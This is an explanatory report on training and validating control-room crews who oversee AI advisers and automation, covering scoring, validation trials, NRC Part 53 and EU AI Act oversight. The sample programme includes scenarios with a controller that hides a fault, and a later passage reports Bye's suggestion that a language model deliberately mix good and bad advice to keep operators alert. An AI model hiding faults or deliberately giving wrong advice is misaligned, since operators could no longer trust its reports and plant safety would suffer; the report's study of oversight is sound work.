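Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States trains electricity grid operators in a simulated control room. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes training with operators from four utilities. During each simulation, a trainer asked them what had changed, what state the grid was in and what would happen next, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The operators tended to go straight from understanding the situation to planning a response, so situation awareness alone did not capture how they thought.

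The laboratory is now developing a 12-hour course in critical thinking. Operators start with a simulation without guidance, then learn to assess a situation, draw conclusions and choose an action, and finish with another simulation. The researchers plan to record which displays operators open after an event and compare them with the best sequence. One of their scores is:

content accuracy = needed displays opened ÷ (needed displays opened + extra displays opened + needed displays missed)

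If the best response uses five displays, and an operator opens four of them and one other, the content accuracy score is 4 ÷ (4 correct + 1 missed + 1 extra), or 67%. The researchers separately score the order in which operators open the displays. Content accuracy could discourage good supervision, because an operator who opens all five displays and a sixth to check the AI's diagnosis scores only 83%. A perfect score also doesn't show that the operator understood the displays, since some AutoCAMS students looked at displays without taking in the information.

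Fallon also describes an AI literacy course for people without a technical background. In one exercise, operators sort examples that a model classified correctly and incorrectly, including false alarms and cases that closely resemble each other. This should teach them which kinds of cases the model gets wrong, which is more useful than knowing that it is right 95% of the time. Fallon's April 2026 presentation does not give results for either course.

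Nuclear plants have little spare simulator time for such exercises. Hall and colleagues cite a 1992 survey in which on-site training simulators ran for an average of 2,000 hours a year, about 38 hours a week. Operators could practise taking over a single controller on a part-scope simulator, which reproduces only some of a plant's systems or controls, and save the full-scope simulator for work with the whole crew. Finnish researchers presented a paper on learning operator skills with part-scope simulators at a conference in June 2025 (ANS, *Nuclear Plant Instrumentation and Control & Human-Machine Interface Technology (NPIC&HMIT 2025)*, 2025).

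AI is also entering training simulators. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that in October 2026 GSE Solutions, which makes simulators, and Nuclearn announced plans to combine their products. Instructors would describe a scenario in ordinary words, and the software would build it. The software would also summarise trainees' performance, adapt quizzes to their weaknesses and explain the plant's physics during a session. Separately, Nuclearn plans to use simulator data to develop decision support for operators.

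Cheaper scenarios could be valuable because trainees need a wide variety, as lessons from one failure carry over poorly to others. But an instructor has to check that each scenario behaves as the plant would. Instructors can also show automation bias, for instance by accepting a summary that misses an operator's mistake. If the same company's AI advises operators and assesses their training, both products may miss the same mistakes. The announcement includes no results from trainees.

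### A sample programme

A plant introducing an AI adviser or controller could combine these findings into a training programme as follows. Most of the tested parts have been shown to work only with students, and nobody has tested the whole programme.

| Part | What operators do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How the AI fails | Learn its inputs, limits and past mistakes | Learning an aid's inputs helped in one experiment; the rest is judgement |
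| Manual drill | Practise common faults and takeovers without AI | Tested with students |
| New faults | Diagnose unpractised faults, with pauses for questions | Weak evidence from students |
| AI failures | Face missed faults, wrong diagnoses and a controller that hides a fault | Tested with students, except for the hidden fault |
| Manual operation | Run selected loops by hand at planned times | Judgement |
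| Refreshers | Repeat the takeovers and AI failures | Practice tested with students; the intervals are judgement |
| Pass criterion | Meet a separate standard for each skill | Judgement |

Operators would start with the manual drill, so that they can diagnose common faults before they see the AI's answers. They would then work through 20 scenarios with the AI, which might be right in 14, miss the fault in three and misdiagnose it in three. Some of the missed faults should come after a long quiet period, when an operator is most likely to have stopped looking. Instructors should explain that the AI fails far more often in the course than in the plant, because operators may otherwise learn to reject good advice.

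Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process manually for a short period each shift. They could begin with a slow, stable loop while a second operator watches. Where a mistake could be dangerous or costly, they should practise on a simulator instead.

The student experiments tested refreshers after one week, but weekly refreshers would be impractical throughout a career. Researchers who followed soldiers trained in emergency first aid found that performance had dropped after two months, and recommended a refresher within that time. Two months is a reasonable starting point for takeovers too, although the tasks are very different. The plant should test each operator's first attempt, before any warm-up, and lengthen the interval only if most operators still pass. Individual practice should come before crew practice, because research on teams has found that a little individual practice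 helps a team keep its skills, while a little team practice does not help individuals keep theirs.

A pass mark needs enough trials to separate good operators from lucky ones. Suppose one operator catches 90% of wrong diagnoses and another catches 50%. With four wrong diagnoses in the test, their chances of passing would be:

| Standard | Catches 90% | Catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Catch all four | 66% | 6% |
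| Catch at least three | 95% | 31% |

The stricter standard fails a third of the good operators, who would have to retrain and retake the test, while the easier one passes nearly a third of the weak operators, who would go back to the console. For a process that can run away in minutes, the stricter standard is worth the extra training. The test also needs cases in which the AI is right, because otherwise an operator could pass by rejecting every diagnosis.

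## Testing and regulating the human-machine team

Operators who all pass their individual tests can still fail as a crew if the displays, procedures, automation and staffing do not fit together. The NRC's review guide for nuclear plants, NUREG-0711 (2012), sets out a detailed method for checking the whole combination. A chemical company could follow the same steps.

### From a plan to a control room

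The process starts with a concept of operations, which describes how people and automation will run the plant together. The US federal regulation *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (eCFR) lists what it must cover for a new reactor, including the plant's goals, the roles of people and automation, staffing, and how the plant will handle normal running, emergencies, maintenance and tests. For a boiler with an AI adviser, the concept might state that the adviser diagnoses faults, the operator acts on them, and one operator looks after two boilers. It would also state what happens when the adviser is out of service.

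Function allocation then assigns each job. The level controller would hold the boiler's water level, the adviser and the operator would share the diagnosis of a failing feedwater pump, and the shutdown system would cut off the fuel.

Designers use task analysis to work out what the operator has to perceive, decide and do. In the failing-pump example, the operator has to compare the valve's position with the flow, check the adviser's diagnosis against both and start the standby pump, perhaps within four minutes. This gives them a list of the readings the operator needs and a time limit. The analysis can also show that the plan won't work, for example if the checks take three minutes and the standby pump takes two more to reach full flow.

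Designers turn the list into screens, alarms and controls, which reviewers compare with the guidelines in NUREG-0700, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*. Revision 4 (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) adds a section on how these resources should work together to support a crew, including displays that everyone in the room can see. It also makes minor changes to five other sections, but not to the one on automation systems, so reviewers judging an AI adviser's screen will rely mostly on older guidelines.

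### What a validation trial measures

In integrated system validation, crews work through realistic scenarios on a simulator of the complete control room. The NRC wants the simulator to include even the displays and controls that a scenario doesn't need, because they can affect how people use the ones nearby. Readings should arrive with the same delays as in the plant, and the lighting and noise should match too.

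The participants should resemble the plant's future staff, which means licensed operators rather than trainers or engineers. The company may not use its own designers, pick its best crews or bring back people from earlier tests. Crews train until their performance levels off, but they do not practise the test scenarios.

For the failing pump, the measures might be as follows (the standards are invented):

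| Measure | Question | Source of the standard | If the crew misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant performance | Did the water level stay above the trip point? | Engineering analysis | Fail |
| Main task | Did the standby pump start within four minutes? | Engineering analysis | Fail |
| Situation awareness | Could the crew name the cause? | Expert judgement | Fail |
| Screen work | How long did it take to find the flow reading? | Existing control room | Investigate |
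| Workload | Was the NASA-TLX score higher than before? | Existing control room | Investigate |

The company has to state which measures decide whether the design passes and which only help explain the results. If a crew misses a pass-or-fail standard, the company must resolve the problem before the design can be accepted.

If situation awareness only helps explain the test results and doesn't count toward passing, a crew can pass without understanding what went wrong. For example, a crew that starts the standby pump on a guess will keep the water level up without knowing why it was falling. A crew that accepts the AI adviser's diagnosis without checking it will also pass whenever the diagnosis is right, so some scenarios have to include wrong advice.

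The number of crews limits what a trial can prove. Suppose eight crews face a scenario once each and all succeed. Even if crews failed 31% of the time, eight successes in a row would happen about once in 20 trials. To rule out a failure rate of one in ten with the same confidence, the company would need 29 successes in a row, and for one in a hundred it would need 299. HSE's planning figures for operators are in that range. Validation can therefore expose a bad design much more easily than it can prove that a good one is reliable.

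The NRC partly allows for this by asking companies to leave a margin of error and record the trial's limits. One limit is that crews on a simulator don't feel the pressure to keep a plant producing. The guide also calls for testing whatever a modification affects, even if the screens stay the same. An update to an AI adviser's model could therefore require a new trial even if operators saw no difference on the display.

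### The 2026 American rule

The NRC wrote NUREG-0711 for large water-cooled reactors. Its new licensing rule, 10 CFR Part 53, covers a wider range of designs. The rule is optional and took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

Part 53 divides plants into two classes. A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" can deal with accidents without its operators, and every other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility". To count as self-reliant, a plant must meet five criteria, which eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets out:

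- It meets the safety limits without relying on anyone to act in an accident.
- Its risk assessment reaches the same result.
- Its function allocation leaves no necessary safety function to a person.
- Credible human errors cannot disable its safety features, and equipment failures do not credibly require anyone to operate them by hand.
- It needs no important human action as an extra layer of defence.

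The fourth criterion is demanding because it covers mistakes as well as inaction. For example, a reactor cooled by natural circulation would need protection against any valve error that could credibly stop the flow.

A plant's class determines who runs it. An interaction-dependent plant needs operators and senior operators, and their numbers must be justified with human factors analysis. A self-reliant plant uses "generally licensed reactor operators", who monitor the reactors, send out staff and carry out their part of the emergency plan. In both classes, licensed operators must be able to shut down the reactor immediately from wherever they work.

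eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* has no separate category for AI in its definitions. It defines automation as any device or system that accomplishes all or part of a function or task. Only licensed people may manipulate the controls that directly affect a reactor's power, according to eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*. However, a plant may change its output automatically in response to outside signals if either an operator or an automated control or protection system can immediately refuse an unsafe demand.

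The NRC will examine some designs more closely than others. Under its *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026), reviewers first describe how the plant will operate, then concentrate on features that matter for safety and could make human actions unreliable. This saves effort on simple designs, but an early misjudgement about what matters could leave a problem unexamined. HFES, the professional society for human factors specialists, supported Part 53 when the NRC proposed it, and wanted the agency to keep at least its existing requirements on operator licences, training and fitness for duty.

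### One crew for several reactors

After Three Mile Island, the NRC fixed the minimum number of licensed operators for each type of site. Companies that wanted different staffing for small or multi-reactor plants had to seek an exemption, as K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) explains. Under Part 53, a company proposes its own numbers and must show they are enough. The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) tells reviewers to check how many reactors each operator is responsible for and whether one control room runs more than one site.

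Coping with an average shift is weak evidence that a shared crew is large enough. Suppose three operators run six reactors, and each reactor needs eight minutes of an operator's time in the first 15 minutes after a trip. The operators have 45 minutes available between them, so they can easily handle one trip. If a grid failure trips all six reactors, they need 48 minutes. A fourth operator would raise the time available to 60 minutes. A reactor design that needs no action for several hours would also solve the problem, so staffing depends heavily on the design. A validation trial should therefore test the smallest permitted crew against the worst event that could affect all the reactors at once.

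Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues write in *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation* that operators may also act on the wrong reactor or mistake one reactor's state for another's. They cite research on remote air traffic control and shipping in which people had serious difficulty managing several locations at once. Similar displays make it easier for operators to move between reactors but may also make the reactors easier to mix up.

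The NRC has approved a smaller crew before. NRC staff accepted a plan for NuScale's small reactor without a dedicated shift technical advisor, an engineer who helps the crew understand unusual events. They relied partly on the control room displays, a staffing trial, an analysis of the operators' tasks and the ample time available to call for help.

Part 53 lets this engineering help come from outside the plant, and the NRC has found a response within ten minutes acceptable. One engineer may serve several plants of similar design if an analysis shows the workload is manageable. The analysis would have to include a regional storm or grid failure, when several crews might call at once.

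### Remote and autonomous reactors

Hughes Green and colleagues define remote operation as commanding and controlling a reactor from outside its site. Staff at a distant centre who only watch the data are doing remote monitoring. The distinction is less clear if they recommend that the local crew test a valve, or if a supervisor at the centre orders a change in power, because it depends on who makes the decision as well as who operates the controls.

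Some remote plants might keep a full local control room as a backup, while others might have only a panel for shutting down the reactor. If there are two control rooms, both crews must know which room is in control, and small differences in colours or terminology between the rooms could mislead the crew taking over about the state of the plant. A plant with only a shutdown panel may have nobody on site to check a doubtful reading.

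NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) lists an April report on remote operation that recommends guidance for reviewers. It also lists a May report on autonomous operation that defines the subject and assesses what further technical basis the NRC needs, so the work on autonomy is at an earlier stage. A third report, on function allocation, had no publication date as of late August.

Morrow and Hughes Green argue that any guidance on autonomy faces a difficulty because operators can have different jobs at plants that are all called autonomous. Operators who can only shut down the reactor need to know when to do that. If the designers also expect them to intervene in unforeseen conditions, they need to understand what the automation is doing and anticipate its limits, which requires much more information and training.

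### Europe's oversight duty

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems rather than whole control rooms. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

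Ordinary process control mostly falls outside this duty. A PID controller that only follows rules written by people is not AI under the Act. In critical infrastructure, the high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI that protects a water network from dangerous pressure probably qualifies, but an AI tool that advises a refinery on saving steam does not. AI in a chemical plant could also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment.

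The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for infrastructure uses. The date that binds companies depends on the amended text.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum standard for crew performance. A company could provide a stop button, a warning about automation bias and a trained operator, and still have crews who follow most of the wrong advice. The AutoCAMS students had received a similar warning. An American-style validation trial would be a good way to test whether the oversight works.

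Cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and other countries issued joint, non-binding guidance in December 2025 on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that run physical equipment. They warn that staff who depend on AI may lose manual skills, and recommend human oversight and safe ways to fall back when the AI fails.

### Estimating the risk from reliance

Bye (2026), who manages the Halden research programme, argues in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that the proof a plant needs should depend on what the AI can affect. For each use, Bye wants designers to ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be.

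An AI controller that holds the level in one tank has few inputs and outputs, so engineers can test it within known limits and rely on a separate shutdown system if it fails. The safety case then depends mainly on the shutdown system. An AI that advises operators is harder to confine, because its output affects the plant through their decisions. A tool that helps engineers search old incident reports needs less proof, but it needs more if someone later uses it to advise operators during an upset.

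Bye considers language models unsuitable for tasks that require nuclear levels of reliability. An AI engineer may be pleased with a model that answers correctly 94% of the time, but nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. Bye wants plants to set operational boundaries according to risk first, then decide what the AI must achieve within them. Bye disagrees with the description of AI as redefining "operational boundaries" in the publicity for *Me, Myself, and AI*, a 2026 NRC conference session.

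Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will fail at a task, so engineers can include those failures in a plant's overall risk. Bye expects existing methods to remain usable because they start from the operator's role, which matters more than whether the software uses AI. This argument is reasonable for identifying possible errors, but it does not solve the problem of estimating how often they occur.

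Suppose operators misdiagnose a certain fault one time in 10, and an AI adviser misdiagnoses it one time in 20. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong one time in 200. But if operators follow 40% of the adviser's wrong diagnoses, close to the rate in the first AutoCAMS experiment, wrong advice will cause an error one time in 50, four times as often as multiplying the two error rates suggests.

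The 40% is also hard to measure. If three of eight crews in a trial followed the wrong advice, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 76%. That rate may also change after the trial, as operators gain trust in the adviser or see it fail. The NRC wants validation trials to check the assumptions behind the most important human actions before analysts finish the risk calculation. With an AI adviser, the plant would need to keep checking those assumptions after startup.

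Bye also suggests, as a "wild idea", that a language model could deliberately mix good and bad advice to keep operators alert. The training experiments give the idea some support. In a working plant, though, operators might reject good advice or miss a deliberate error, so a simulator would be a safer place to try it.

### Who answers for an approved action

Under management by consent, nothing happens without the operator's approval, which seems to leave the operator in charge. Critics object that the operator may then take the blame for decisions the software effectively made.

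Operators have real control over an AI system's proposals only if they have enough time to check them, readings that could show them to be wrong, and the authority to refuse them. Suppose the system makes 40 proposals in a shift and each takes six minutes to check properly, for a total of four hours. An operator with only one spare hour will approve 30 of them without a proper check. If one of those turns out to be wrong, the operator will have approved it, but the company will have chosen a workload that made it impossible to check them all. The Buncefield investigators reasoned similarly when they mainly blamed management.

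Approval can stop mistakes, so the objection goes too far if it treats every approval as a formality. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, more than half of the students with an aid did not follow its wrong diagnosis. However, more than two in five did, which makes approval a weak safeguard.

A validation trial run at the pace of a real shift, with some wrong proposals included, could show how much responsibility an operator can fairly carry. If crews stopped nearly all the wrong proposals, it would be reasonable to hold a trained operator responsible for approving one without checking it. If they stopped only half, the company should not count operator approval as a safeguard, and would have to slow the proposals down, narrow what the software may propose or add independent protection.

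Self-reliant plants raise a similar issue. Their safety must not depend on operators, yet Part 53 requires enough staff for "a continuity of responsibility for facility operations at all times". Operators can be held responsible for how they monitor the plant and whether they shut it down when they should. They have much less control over a sequence of automatic actions that the designers built to work without them.
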